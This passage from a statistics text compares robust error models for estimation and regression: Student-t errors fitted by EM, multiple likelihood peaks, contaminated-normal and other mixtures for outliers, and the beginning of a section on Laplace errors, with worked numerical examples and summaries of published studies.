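The slope of the score is (ν + 1)(ν − z²)/(ν + z²)², which changes sign at z = √ν. An observation's influence on the estimate therefore grows with its distance from the centre up to √ν scale units, where the score peaks at (ν + 1)/(2√ν), and then declines. For ν = 4, the peak is 1.25, two scale units from the centre.

| Distance z | Pull, ν = 1 | Pull, ν = 4 | Pull, ν = 10 | Pull, normal |
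|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.57 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 1.74 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 1.57 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 22 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 22 |

Under the formula, readings at distances z and ν/z have equal influence on the fit. With ν = 4, a reading ten units out has the same influence as one 0.4 units out. But influence declines gradually with distance. At five units it is still more than two thirds of its peak, so a cluster of moderate outliers on one side can shift a t fit noticeably.

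### Power-law tails and missing moments

Far from the centre, the probability of a Student-t error larger than z falls as a power law, like z^(−ν). For ν = 4, 4.0% of errors exceed three scale units and 0.39% exceed six, roughly a tenfold drop. Further out, each doubling of the distance divides the probability by nearly 16. Under a normal distribution, the probability falls by a factor of more than a million between three units and six.

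The tails are so heavy that some moments do not exist. The mean of |e|ᵏ is finite only if k is smaller than ν, because otherwise the rare huge errors contribute without limit. So the mean exists for ν above 1, the variance for ν above 2 and the kurtosis for ν above 4. The variance is σ²ν/(ν − 2), so the standard deviation is larger than σ. At ν = 4, it is 1.41σ.

Bailey's fitted ν of 1.64 for laboratory comparisons implies an infinite variance. Ordinary averaging works badly under such errors, and under Cauchy errors the mean of a thousand readings is as widely scattered as a single one. The likelihood estimate of μ avoids this problem because it depends on the bounded score rather than the raw errors. μ is the median and centre of symmetry for every ν, so it is well defined even when the distribution has no mean.

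### Fitting the model with the EM algorithm

The weight of a reading is the expected value of its precision λ. Under t errors λ has a gamma distribution with shape and rate ν/2, so before anyone sees the reading its density is proportional to

λ^(ν/2 − 1) × exp(−νλ/2).

A residual of z has a normal likelihood proportional to λ^(1/2) × exp(−λz²/2). Multiplying the two gives

λ^((ν+1)/2 − 1) × exp(−(ν + z²)λ/2),

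which is again a gamma distribution, now with shape (ν + 1)/2 and rate (ν + z²)/2. Its mean is the shape divided by the rate, and that is the weight (ν + 1)/(ν + z²).

For a fixed ν, each cycle computes these weights (the expectation step) and then uses them to update μ and σ (the maximisation step).

To illustrate this with the six readings from the introductory example, we set ν = 4 and start from the median, 10.05, and the rescaled median absolute deviation, 0.222.

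| Reading | Starting z | First weight | Weight at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | −1.12 | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| 9.9 | −0.67 | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| 10.0 | −0.22 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| 10.1 | 0.22 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 10.2 | 0.67 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| 15.0 | 22.3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The first weights add up to 5.67, and the new estimate is 10.02, against 10.83 for the plain mean. Further cycles hardly move it.

The scale estimate is less robust than the location estimate. It rises from 0.222 to 0.243 in the first cycle and settles near 0.33, about twice the standard deviation of the five good readings. At convergence, the reading of 15.0 contributes about four fifths of the sum that determines σ², despite its weight of 0.02, because the sum multiplies each weight by a squared distance. The product w(z)z² approaches ν + 1 as the reading moves away. In *Robust mixture modelling using the t distribution*, Peel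 and McLachlan (2000) make the general point that a distant outlier's effect on the location vanishes, while its effect on the scale stays bounded but does not disappear.

They also report that dividing by Σ wᵢ instead of n when updating σ² speeds up the algorithm with little extra computation. Both versions reach the same solution. There, the σ² update gives Σ wᵢzᵢ² = n, and the weight formula gives wᵢ(ν + zᵢ²) = ν + 1 for every reading. Summing the second equation over the readings and substituting the first gives Σ wᵢ = n, so the two divisors are equal. In the example, dividing by Σ wᵢ gives 0.250 after one cycle instead of 0.243, a little closer to the final value.

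If ν is unknown, each cycle of the fitting procedure needs an additional one-dimensional search, and convergence is slower. If ν is fixed, the procedure is a form of M-estimation, so someone who doubts the t distribution can still use the estimate. Azzalini and Genton (2008), in *Robust Likelihood Methods Based on the Skew-t and Related Distributions*, nevertheless see an advantage in an explicit distribution, because the quantities being estimated are parameters of a stated model. With skewed data, an M-estimator converges to the solution of an equation that usually has no simple interpretation. The advantage depends on the model being approximately right, since a symmetric t fitted to skewed errors has the same difficulty.

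### Independent errors and one joint t

All of this requires each error to have its own precision. A similarly named model, which Arnold Zellner proposed for regression in 1976, gives the whole sample one precision λ, so the vector of all n errors follows a single multivariate t distribution. Each error taken alone still has a t distribution, as in the independent model, and the errors are uncorrelated. But they are not independent, because a single draw of λ sets the scale of all of them.

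The joint density is proportional to

σ^(−n) × (1 + S/(νσ²))^(−(ν+n)/2), where S = Σ(yᵢ − μ)².

The joint likelihood depends on μ only through the sum of squares S and is largest when S is smallest. The estimate is therefore the ordinary mean, or least squares in a regression, whatever the value of ν. Maximising over σ gives σ² = S/n, the same as under normal errors. Every observation has the same expected precision, (ν + n)/(ν + Σ zᵢ²), so the weights cancel from the average. For the six readings, the joint model gives an estimate of 10.83.

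Several authors had taken this agreement with least squares as evidence that the standard methods were robust to heavy tails. Breusch, Robertson and Welsh, in *The emperor's new clothes*, showed that the joint t model and the Gaussian model, though mathematically different, are indistinguishable for statistical inference. A sample from the joint t model is a normal sample whose spread was drawn at random, and the draw cannot be detected from a single sample. The sample contains no outliers in the relevant sense, since no error is large compared with the others.

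The data may be equally uninformative about ν. One sample contains only one draw of λ, so it provides very little information about the distribution of λ. *Posterior inference on the degrees of freedom parameter in multivariate-t regression models* (Chib, Osiewalski and Steel, 1991) gives general conditions under which the posterior for ν is the same as the prior, and an example in which some learning is possible.

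The name "multivariate t" can refer to two different models. When each observation consists of several measurements, giving each observation its own multivariate t, independent of the others, is a good robust model. With q measurements per observation, the weight becomes (ν + q)/(ν + d), where d is the squared distance of the whole observation from its fitted value, allowing for correlations. One bad measurement therefore reduces the weight of the whole observation. Nguyen, Ruiz-Gazen and colleagues, in *Multivariate Student versus Multivariate Gaussian Regression Models with Application to Finance*, call the two models the independent and the uncorrelated Student models, and give a reweighting algorithm for the independent one. They also prove that the maximum likelihood estimator of the covariance matrix is asymptotically biased in the uncorrelated model.

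### More than one peak

The usual computational objection to t errors is that their log likelihood is not concave. A concave function has no separate local peaks, so any uphill search finds its maximum. The t log likelihood for a single observation is concave only within √ν scale units of the centre and convex beyond, so the sum over observations can have several local maxima.

With Student-t errors and a fixed scale σ, the likelihood for the centre can have two peaks even with only two readings. When each reading lies d scale units from their midpoint, the likelihood is highest at the midpoint if d is less than √ν. If d is greater, the midpoint is a local minimum with a peak on each side. With ν = 4, this happens once the readings are more than four scale units apart.

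More data on one side can remove the second peak. For the six readings with σ held at 0.222, the likelihood for ν = 4 still has a second peak at about 14.69, and the Cauchy likelihood also had one. At ν = 5 there is no second peak, because the five readings on one side together pull harder than a single reading can.

Estimating σ makes a larger difference. With ν = 4 and the worst starting point, μ = 15.0 and σ = 0.222, σ doubles after one cycle because five of the six readings are more than 20 scale units from the starting μ. The larger σ gives those five readings more weight, and successive estimates of μ are 14.81, 14.27, 12.75 and 10.97, on the way to 10.02. The second peak existed only because σ was fixed at a value too small for μ near 15. In general, the likelihood has a single peak when μ and σ are the only unknowns and ν is fixed at 1 or more, except in samples where many readings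 coincide.

Regression is less forgiving. Imagine three tight clusters of equal size that do not lie on a line. A line through any two of them fits two thirds of the data almost perfectly. As σ shrinks towards zero, each point on the line multiplies the likelihood by about 1/σ and each point off it by about σ^ν. If m of the n points fit exactly, the likelihood behaves like

σ^(ν(n − m) − m),

which grows without limit when ν is less than m/(n − m). With m = 2n/3 this means any ν below 2, so each of the three possible lines is a separate peak even though σ is free. At ν = 4 the same thing requires more than 80% of the points to fit exactly.

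This calculation also explains why Fernández and Steel, in *Multivariate Student-t Regression Models*, found that the likelihood with independent t errors is unbounded towards the edge of the parameter space, which makes searching for its global maximum pointless. A regression with p coefficients can always fit p of the n observations exactly, so the likelihood always has a spike if the search allows ν below p/(n − p). With one location parameter and six readings, this limit is 0.2, and few people would consider a ν that small. With 60 coefficients and 100 observations, it is 1.5.

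That probably explains part of the trouble Ng and colleagues had when fitting models with ν free in simulations with 100 observations and a true ν of 2. Their optimiser failed in about 3.4% of runs with 40 coefficients and in 66.8% with 60. Even when it reported success, the objective was sometimes so flat or unstable that the estimate of ν was unreliable. In their main study, with 300 observations or more, at most two runs in 500 ended in an error.

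In practice users fix ν, or keep it away from very small values, and start from a sensible centre and scale. They can also run the fit from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood, which is worthwhile in any regression with many coefficients. A Bayesian analysis averages over the peaks instead of choosing one, but its sampling algorithm still has to move between them. Martin and Mortlock expect a single region of high probability once there are more than a few tens of data points. Their sampling problems occurred mainly at low ν, and rewriting the t distribution as a mixture of normals reduced them but did not eliminate them. Non-concavity therefore calls for care when ν is small or there are many coefficients, but it is a weak objection to estimating a single location with ν = 4.

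### Astronomical regression with t-cup

Martin and Mortlock designed their method, t-cup, to fit straight lines when both the predictors and the response contain measurement error. It models the scatter of objects around the line with a t distribution and the measurement errors with a normal distribution. They also tried t distributions for both, but that model was difficult to sample and often predicted much larger outliers than the real data contained. They chose a t distribution for the scatter because the results remain reliable when the scatter does not follow one, not because they believe that galaxies or quasars scatter that way.

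Simulations test how t-cup, a regression model with Student-t scatter, handles outliers. In one, 90% of 200 points scattered normally around the true relationship and the other 10% had ten times the standard deviation, so the data came from a contaminated normal rather than a t distribution. The t-cup fit recovered the true coefficients, while an otherwise identical model with normal scatter gave clearly displaced ones. In another, one of 12 points was moved about 20 standard deviations from the line. The t-cup results with that point included were consistent with the normal model's results without it.

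The choice of error model made less difference when the scatter followed a Laplace distribution. The normal and Student-t models both recovered the slope and intercept from 25 points, and the normal model's only error was to overstate the scatter. The same pattern held over 400 simulated data sets. Replacing normal errors therefore affected the coefficients most when a minority of points were far out, and much less when the tails were only moderately heavy.

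The t-cup method also changed a published estimate of the slope between X-ray spectrum and relative brightness for 39 quasars. An established normal model gave 1.40 ± 0.60, and t-cup gave 2.00 ± 0.33. The true slope is unknown, so the narrower interval doesn't prove that t-cup's estimate is better. Martin and Mortlock suspect that their prior may favour too little scatter, because t-cup estimated less scatter than earlier analyses did in two real data sets.

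### Regression with many predictors

With many predictors, a few bad observations can also affect which predictors an analyst keeps. Arashi tested t errors in a regression with 30 predictors, six responses and 100 observations, using the same prior for the coefficients under t and normal errors. When the true errors had a t distribution with ν = 3, the error in the estimated coefficients was 1.03 under the normal model and 0.64 under the t model. When the true errors were normal, the two models had almost equal coefficient errors, at 0.58 and 0.57. These are averages over only 15 simulated data sets, but the comparison isolates the effect of the error model because nothing else changed.

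In a second experiment, Arashi took normal data and moved one response value up to 30 standard deviations away. The normal model's coefficient error rose from 0.38 to 0.66, while the t model's stayed near 0.47. The t model was therefore less accurate than the normal model until the outlier grew large.

The weights can themselves be informative. Arashi applied the method with ν = 4 to 776 months of American economic data, and the lowest weights fell on the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic months of 2020–2021, although the model had no information about either event. About 18% of months had weights below 0.5. Prediction of held-out data improved by only 1%, so here the weights were more useful as a diagnostic than for forecasting. A low weight is not enough to justify discounting a financial crisis, because whether an economist should do so depends on the question being studied.

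Choosing the t family still commits the analyst to power-law tails. De and Ghosh (2026) relax this restriction in *Posterior Mode-Guided Dimension Reduction for Bayesian Model Averaging in Heavy-Tailed Linear Regression* by using the data to choose between t and hyperbolic errors. A parameter of the hyperbolic distribution moves it from the normal to the Laplace, so its tails are never heavier than exponential. Their method first searches for promising predictors with the tail parameter fixed, then samples over the retained predictors, both error families and a grid of tail values. In the first stage they fix ν at 4.1, partly because of Fernández and Steel's warning and partly so that the first four moments exist.

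A simulation with 400 observations and between 1,000 and 1,500 candidate predictors compared the proposed method with methods based on normal and Laplace errors. Under t errors with ν = 2.05, the proposed method found essentially all of the 50 real predictors and wrongly kept 0.2% of the irrelevant ones. The normal method missed about 11% of the real predictors, and the Laplace method kept about 5% of the irrelevant ones. On a melanoma data set with 1,000 genes, the proposed method kept a median of 21 genes and the Laplace method 456, but the Laplace method usually predicted slightly better.

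The three methods also differ in their priors and algorithms, so the results do not isolate the effect of the error distribution. The Laplace method's worst false-positive rate, 29%, occurred with normal errors, so heavy tails cannot have caused it. Arashi's comparison is better evidence for t errors themselves. De and Ghosh show that an analyst need not commit to either exponential or power-law tails, even with more predictors than observations.

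## The case for a mixture of Gaussians

Under a t distribution, precision varies continuously from one reading to the next, so there is no sharp line between sound and faulty readings. Real faults are often all-or-nothing, as when someone miscopies a number or a sensor sticks. The contaminated normal describes this directly, with a share ε of the errors having k times the standard deviation of the rest. Fitting this model also gives the probability that each reading is faulty, which helps an analyst decide which ones to check.

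The Gaussian mixture model of errors is older than Student's distribution. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Newcomb, Simon*, the astronomer Simon Newcomb found in 1882 that 684 observations of transits of Mercury did not follow a normal distribution, even without some of the extreme values. Pooling observations of different precision could produce such errors. In 1886 Newcomb fitted a mixture of normals, all centred on zero, to the residuals from a sample mean, and used it to compute an estimate that gave discordant observations less weight. Guttorp, in *Simon Newcomb*, adds that Newcomb objected to rules for rejecting outliers because the estimate jumps when a reading crosses the cut-off.

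Tukey's 1960 calculation made the model familiar to statisticians. Box and Tiao gave it a Bayesian treatment in 1968, and Aitkin and Wilson fitted it with the EM algorithm in 1980. Chen and Box examined nine real data sets in 1979 and found that a contaminated normal described the errors adequately once they had allowed for changes in mean and variance, such as those caused by start-up problems early in an experiment.

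Many astronomers know the approach from *Data analysis recipes* (Hogg, Bovy and Lang, 2010), a tutorial on fitting a straight line to data. According to Astrobites' *Astrostatistics*, Hogg objects to sigma-clipping because it does not optimise any objective function. Nobody can therefore say whether a clipped fit is better or worse than a line obtained another way, and the repeated clipping may never converge. A mixture has a likelihood, so neither problem arises in the same form.

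### The probability that a reading is faulty

With φ as the standard normal density, the contaminated normal density of a standardised residual z is

f(z) = (1 − ε)φ(z) + (ε/k)φ(z/k).

The two terms are the contributions of sound and faulty readings. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a reading at z is faulty is the faulty share of the total:

p(z) = (ε/k)φ(z/k) / f(z).

The odds are easier to interpret:

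p(z)/(1 − p(z)) = ε/((1 − ε)k) × exp((z²/2)(1 − 1/k²)).

At the centre, the odds that a reading is faulty are lower than the prior odds ε/(1 − ε) by a factor of k, because faulty readings are spread thinly. Further out, the odds grow roughly like exp(z²/2), so the probability that a reading is faulty rises from near zero to near one within about two scale units.

A sound reading has precision 1 and a faulty one has precision 1/k². The weight of a reading is its expected precision, so

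w(z) = 1 − p(z) + p(z)/k² and ψ(z) = z[1 − p(z) + p(z)/k²].

Differentiating −log f(z) gives the same score. The table shows the outlier probability and the pull for ε = 0.1 and two values of k.

| Distance z | p(z), k = 3 | Pull, k = 3 | p(z), k = 10 | Pull, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.68 | 0.07 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.22 | 0.49 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
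| 5 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 22 | 1.00 | 2.44 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

For k = 3, the pull at first rises almost in proportion to the distance, peaks at 1.73 about 2.25 units from the centre, and drops to 0.51 at about 4.3 units as p(z) approaches 1. Beyond that point the model treats the reading as faulty, and the pull rises again with a slope of 1/k², passing its earlier peak at about 15.6 units. For k = 10, the second rise is so slow that the pull does not return to its peak of 2.02 until about 200 units.

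The outlier probabilities depend on ε and k, most strongly for doubtful readings. At three units, p(z) is 0.67 with ε = 0.1 and k = 3, but 0.49 if k is 10, and only 0.16 if k stays at 3 and ε drops to 0.01. A reading 22 units out is clearly suspect without a model, but the probability for a reading at three units partly reflects the analyst's assumptions about faults.

*Fast, Slow, Early, Late* (2021), a study of massive galaxies, uses much more extreme settings. It fits spectra with a mixture in which an outlying pixel has 50 times its stated uncertainty. The share of outliers is left free, and the fitted value is typically 0.1%. With those values, a pixel has to lie about 4.7 stated uncertainties from the fit before it is more likely to be an outlier than not, and a clear outlier keeps 1/2,500 of its original weight. The study also fits a factor that multiplies all the uncertainties, to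 guard against generally misjudged error bars, and its fitted value is very close to 1.

### Fitting the model to the six readings

For this model, the missing data in the EM algorithm are the labels "sound" and "faulty". Each cycle computes the outlier probability pᵢ of every reading, turns it into a weight with the formula above, and then updates μ and σ as in the Student-t fit. If ε is unknown, its new value is the average of the pᵢ. If k is unknown, the new k² is the average of zᵢ² weighted by the pᵢ, with a lower limit of 1. Here ε stays at 0.1 and k at either 3 or 10.

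Starting again from μ = 10.05 and σ = 0.222, the first step gives the following probabilities and weights for the six readings.

| Reading | Starting z | p, k = 3 | Weight, k = 3 | p, k = 10 | Weight, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | −1.12 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 9.9 | −0.67 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10.0 | −0.22 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10.1 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
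| 10.2 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 15.0 | 22.3 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The four readings from 9.9 to 10.2 are symmetric around 10.05, so their weighted distances from it cancel out, leaving those of 9.8 and 15.0. With k = 3, these are −0.24 and +0.55. Their sum, 0.31, divided by the total weight of 4.91, is 0.06, so the new estimate is 10.11. With k = 10, the weighted distance is +0.05 for 15.0 and still −0.24 for 9.8, and the estimate is 10.01.

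In both versions the 15.0 is certain to be faulty, so their results differ only because they give faulty readings different weights. The model treats a faulty reading as an unbiased measurement of μ whose error has k times the usual standard deviation. One sound reading therefore carries as much information about μ as nine faulty ones if k is 3, or a hundred if k is 10. This treatment is reasonable for an instrument with a noisy state, but it makes little sense for a miscopied digit, which has no tendency to fall around the true value. An analyst who expects such mistakes should choose a large k.

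Choosing k too small damages the estimate of σ more than the estimate of μ. After one cycle σ has risen from 0.222 to 0.68 with k = 3, but only to 0.24 with k = 10, and neither value changes much afterwards. The five good readings have a standard deviation of 0.16. With k = 3, the wide component starts with a standard deviation of 0.67, so the reading of 15.0 is more than seven of its standard deviations away. Increasing σ until the wide component reaches that reading improves the likelihood, although it makes the narrow component much too wide for the other five.

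Bayesian versions were once hard to compute. The likelihood is a product of n brackets with two terms each, so the exact posterior for μ is a sum over every possible labelling of the readings. Six readings have 64 labellings, but thirty have over a billion. Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991) note that Box and Tiao and several later writers on such models all commented on the computational difficulties. Gibbs sampling, which Verdinelli and Wasserman illustrate on a contaminated normal among other models, avoids the sum. It alternates between drawing a label for each reading given μ and σ, and drawing μ and σ given the labels. The share of draws in which a reading is labelled "faulty" estimates the probability that it is an outlier.

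### Faulty readings with a centre of their own

Aitkin and Wilson also considered mixtures whose components have different means. If faults tend to push readings in one direction, the faulty component can be centred at μ + δ instead of μ, as in a model that Abraham and Box proposed in 1978. Suppose both components have the same width and δ is in scale units. The score is then

ψ(z) = z − p(z)δ,

so a reading that is certainly faulty pulls as if someone had first subtracted the offset from it. When δ is unknown, the faulty readings determine δ and contribute practically nothing to μ. In the six-reading example, δ would absorb the gap between 15.0 and the rest, and μ would be 10.0.

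Many astronomers instead give the faulty points a distribution unconnected with the quantity of interest. *Data and 2D scaling relations for galaxies in Abell 1689* (2012) writes out this version of the likelihood, following Hogg and colleagues:

L = Π [(1 − ε) × (density of yᵢ around the line) + ε × (density of yᵢ around Y)],

where Y is a separate centre for bad data, with its own scatter. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods for Bayesian Data Analysis in Astronomy* (2017) has a simulated example of the kind of data it suits. There, 40 of 50 points scatter around the line y = 2x + 10 and the other ten come from a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 5, whatever their x.

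This change has a larger effect on outliers than it may appear to. Moving the line no longer changes the density of a faulty point, so when one differentiates the log likelihood with respect to the fitted value, the second term drops out. What remains is

ψ(z) = z[1 − p(z)].

As p(z) approaches 1, the pull goes to zero and the second climb disappears. Strictly speaking, though, the model is no longer a distribution for the error, because it doesn't treat faulty points as deviations from the line. It also requires estimating the centre and scatter of the bad data, often from very few points.

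### A flat background

A constant density for faulty readings avoids those extra quantities. Suppose the instrument can display anything from 0 to 20 and a fault makes every value equally likely, so faulty readings have density 1/20. With ε = 0.1 and the same starting values as before, the outlier probability passes one half at 3.4 scale units. The pull is 0.39 at four units and 0.006 at five. The reading of 15.0 has almost no weight, and one EM step gives an estimate of 10.00.

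When the readings have no natural limits, a constant density cannot integrate to one, so its height c must be set some other way. In *Outlier detection through mixtures with an improper component*, Novi Inverardi and Taufer (2020) set c using the data and a user-supplied share of good readings. Each EM cycle chooses c so that the readings' average probability of being good equals that share. The other steps are the ordinary EM updates for a normal distribution, weighted by these probabilities.

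They tested the method on 35 draws from a standard normal distribution and five added values: −30, −15, 6, 31 and 40. Given 87.5% as the proportion of good readings, the algorithm took seven iterations to reach a mean of −0.0361 and a variance of 0.9491. The 35 good readings have a mean of −0.0362 and a variance of 0.9484, so the fit was almost the same as if the five bad values had been deleted. Even the 6, the least extreme of them, had a probability of only 0.0008 of being good.

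That test is easy because the algorithm was given the right share. For an unknown share, Novi Inverardi and Taufer use what they call a heuristic rule, trying a range of values and choosing the one that makes c smallest. They reason that c almost vanishes when the assumed share matches the proportion of readings that fit the normal component, because the few left over can lie anywhere. The rule gave 88% on the same data. In clean data, c declined steadily without reaching zero.

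### A normal core with heavy tails

The wide component can also be a t distribution. Tak, Ellis and Ghosh (2017), in *Robust and Accurate Inference via a Mixture of Gaussian and Student's t*, object to both of the usual models. A t distribution for every reading wastes precision when most errors are normal, while a mixture of two Gaussians treats the inflation factor k as known. In their model an error is normal with probability 1 − θ and follows a t distribution with the same centre and scale otherwise. The score is

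ψ(z) = z[1 − p(z) + p(z)(ν + 1)/(ν + z²)],

where p(z) is now the probability that the error came from the t component. Far out, this falls like (ν + 1)/z. With ν = 4, the pull is 0.23 at 22 units, almost the same as for two Gaussians with k = 10, but at 100 units it is 0.05 against 1.0.

The two kinds of mixture are closely related. Tak and colleagues generate the t component by giving each outlier its own random variance inflation factor, so setting that factor to the same constant for every outlier gives a mixture of two Gaussians. To fit either mixture, an existing Gibbs sampler for normal errors only has to multiply the variance of each reading labelled "outlier" by its inflation factor, and update the labels and any random factors at the end of each cycle.

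They compared four error models on two simulated problems. The first imitates surgical results from 31 hospitals and is used to estimate the average quality and its variance between hospitals. To create outliers, they moved three of the observations by 4, 5 and 6 times their standard errors. The second imitates the brightness of a quasar on 242 nights, seven of them with outlying values, and is used to estimate how strongly the brightness varies in the short term and over what timescale. The table gives the distance between the posterior mean and the true value, with all three quantities on a logarithmic scale.

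| Error model | Variance between hospitals | Quasar variability | Quasar timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.40 | 0.72 | 1.42 |
| Student-t | 1.26 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Two Gaussians | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Gaussian plus t | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

Both mixtures beat the t model in every column, and the Gaussian-plus-t mixture is always the most accurate of the three. But each column comes from a single simulated data set. For the hospitals, the 95% intervals from the three robust models are between 4.3 and 5.1 units wide, so the differences among them could easily be due to chance. The quasar results are stronger evidence, because the t model's interval for the variability excludes the true value while the intervals from both mixtures contain it. Even there, the simulation slightly favours the Gaussian-plus-t model, because its outliers are seven real observations which that model had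 flagged, and because Tak and colleagues chose the simulated series that most resembled the real one out of a million. For the quasar's average brightness, plain normal errors gave the most accurate estimate of the four models.

The outlier probabilities show why the mixtures differ. The two-Gaussian model was better at recognizing ordinary readings, and gave most of them outlier probabilities near zero. But it was also more likely to flag genuine readings that happened to be large, such as those from two of the untouched hospitals. Giving those readings less weight made the hospitals look more alike than they were.

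The results also depend on the prior for θ. Tak and colleagues used a prior that expects about 1% of readings to be outliers and has as much weight as the whole data set. With only 20 readings, four of them outliers, such a prior can outweigh the data, so that the model classifies the outliers as normal and the estimate is as biased as under normal errors. For samples under about 30, they recommend a uniform prior on θ, which gives results similar to those of the t model. The mixture therefore loses most of its advantage over a t distribution in small samples, where a few bad readings affect the estimate most.

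One proposal instead combines a normal core with a filtered-log-Pareto distribution, whose tails are heavier than those of any t distribution.

### Do faults form a Gaussian group?

The obvious objection to the contaminated normal is that faults have many causes, and there is no reason to expect them to follow a normal distribution centred on the true value. Punzo and McNicholas (2013), in *Parsimonious mixtures of multivariate contaminated normal distributions*, build their method on the model but concede that it cannot accommodate asymmetric contamination or tight groups of outliers. They reserve it for mild outliers, which a sufficiently flexible distribution can describe. For gross outliers, which follow no distribution, they recommend a method that suppresses them, such as trimming.

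Users of the model reply that the second component doesn't have to be accurate. *Galaxy And Mass Assembly* (2014) treats bad data as an additional source of error in both coordinates, and repeats a remark by Hogg and colleagues that the method's power "comes simply from modelling" the outliers. The wide component only has to give outliers a higher density than the narrow one does. Their weight then falls to about 1/k², whatever pattern they form.

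A calculation shows that this reply holds better for distant faults than for near ones. Suppose 90% of readings are standard normal and the other 10% all sit at a single point, which is about as unlike a wide centred Gaussian as faults can be. Let σ be known and ε = 0.1. If the bad readings are 20 units away, the mean shifts by 2.0, the mixture estimate with k = 3 by about 0.28, and the one with k = 10 by about 0.02, so the wrong shape hardly matters if k is large. If the bad readings are only 2.5 units away, the mean shifts by 0.25 and the mixture estimates by 0.22 and 0.24. The mixtures offer almost no protection here because a reading's pull on their estimates peaks near 2.5 units.

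Two regression papers from January 2026 test the contaminated normal error model on data with several kinds of fault. Skhosana and Yao (2026), in *Nonparametric contaminated Gaussian mixture of regressions*, study data from two hidden groups, each with its own curve relating the response to a predictor. Their algorithm weights each observation by the same 1 − p + p/k², multiplied by the probability that the observation belongs to the group. The table gives the average error of the fitted curves over 500 simulated data sets of 2,000 observations.

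| True errors | Normal model | Contaminated normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.173 | 0.174 |
| 10% with 20 times the variance | 0.263 | 0.195 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 1.844 | 0.195 |
| 5% replaced by uniform noise | 1.237 | 0.188 |

The contaminated model assumed the wrong error distribution in the last two rows but still did nearly as well as with clean data. It also lost almost no accuracy when the errors were normal. The normal model probably fails this badly only on data with hidden groups, where a few extreme values can dominate the fit of one of the two curves. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because the paper's tables list the same errors for the group proportions in all five scenarios, which looks like a mistake.

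Skhosana and Yao also fitted American house prices against economic growth from 1990 to 2002. On the original data, the estimated k was close to 1, the contaminated and normal models gave nearly the same curves, and normal errors did better on the usual model selection criteria. They then added five identical outliers, the kind of tight group Punzo and McNicholas warn about. The contaminated model's curves barely changed, while the normal model's moved a long way.

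Mambondimumwe, Skhosana and Nakhaei Rad (2026), in *Robust semi-parametric mixtures of linear experts using the contaminated Gaussian distribution*, fit a straight line to each group and let the probability of belonging to each group vary with the predictor. They replaced 10% of the responses with uniform noise between −15 and 15 in samples of 200. On average, the model with normal errors underestimated the intercept of the second line by 0.44 and overestimated the first group's scale by 1.35, when the true scale was 1. The model with contaminated normal errors estimated the intercept almost exactly and underestimated the scale by 0.05. When the errors followed a t distribution with ν = 3, the two models had similar average errors in the coefficients. Symmetric heavy tails mainly increase the variation from sample to sample, which the published mean squared errors leave out because they are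 only the squares of the average errors.

Real faults can also form a group of their own. Novi Inverardi and Taufer applied their flat background to 344 samples of concentrated grape must, some of which producers had adulterated with sugar from other plants. The adulterated samples cluster together, and an earlier analysis had described them with a second normal component. Although the flat background does not match the shape of that cluster, it gave an estimate of 76% for the share of unadulterated samples, in line with the 261 that the earlier analysis had found.

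## The case for Laplace errors

A Student-t model needs a value for ν, and a contaminated normal needs values for ε and k. The Laplace distribution has only a centre and a scale, so the analyst has no tail setting to choose or estimate. Every reading has equal influence on the estimated centre, however far away it lies, and the log likelihood has no false peaks where a search could stop. The resulting estimate of the centre is the median, which anyone can find by sorting the data. Kotz, Kozubowski and Podgórski (2001), in *Historical Background*, recall that the statistician E. B. Wilson argued as early as 1923 that many economic series "may be better treated by the median than by the mean".

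### Laplace's law of 1774

Pierre-Simon Laplace published the distribution at the age of 25, in a 1774 memoir. Stigler (1986, *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*) considers it arguably the most influential article on mathematical statistics before 1800. Laplace wanted to know how to choose a single value from three observations of an event's time. He required the error curve to be symmetric, to fall towards zero as errors grow and to enclose an area of one (Kuusela, 2012, *Laplace*).

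Many curves meet those conditions. To choose among them, Laplace reasoned that he had no grounds for supposing that the slope of the curve followed a different law from its height. He therefore made the two proportional, so that φ′(x) = −mφ(x) for positive x. The solution is

φ(x) = (m/2) exp(−m|x|),

which is the Laplace density with scale b = 1/m. The economist John Maynard Keynes was not convinced. Keynes (1911), in *The Principal Averages and the Laws of Error which Lead to Them*, calls the assumptions somewhat arbitrary and suspects that Laplace reached the formula by another route.

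Laplace treated all true values as equally likely beforehand and took as his estimate the point that the truth was as likely to fall below as above. In modern terms this is the median of the posterior distribution, not the median of the observations. He also proved that this point minimises the expected absolute error, a result that Gill (2021), in *Laplace’s “Memoire sur la Probabilite des Causes par le Evenemens.” (1774)*, sets out in modern notation. For readings of 9.8, 10.0 and 15.0 with b = 0.2, Laplace's method gives 10.03, whereas the most probable value is the middle reading, 10.0. Keynes points out that Laplace never noticed that his law makes the sample median the most probable value, and that he later dropped the law in favour of the normal.

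Keynes started with each kind of average and asked which error law would make it the most probable value. If positive and negative errors of equal size are equally likely, the arithmetic mean requires the normal law. For the median, the simplest answer is Laplace's law.

### From the likelihood to the median

The Laplace density of an observation is

f(y) = (1/(2b)) exp(−|y − μ|/b),

so the log likelihood of n observations is

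−n log(2b) − (1/b) Σ|yᵢ − μ|.

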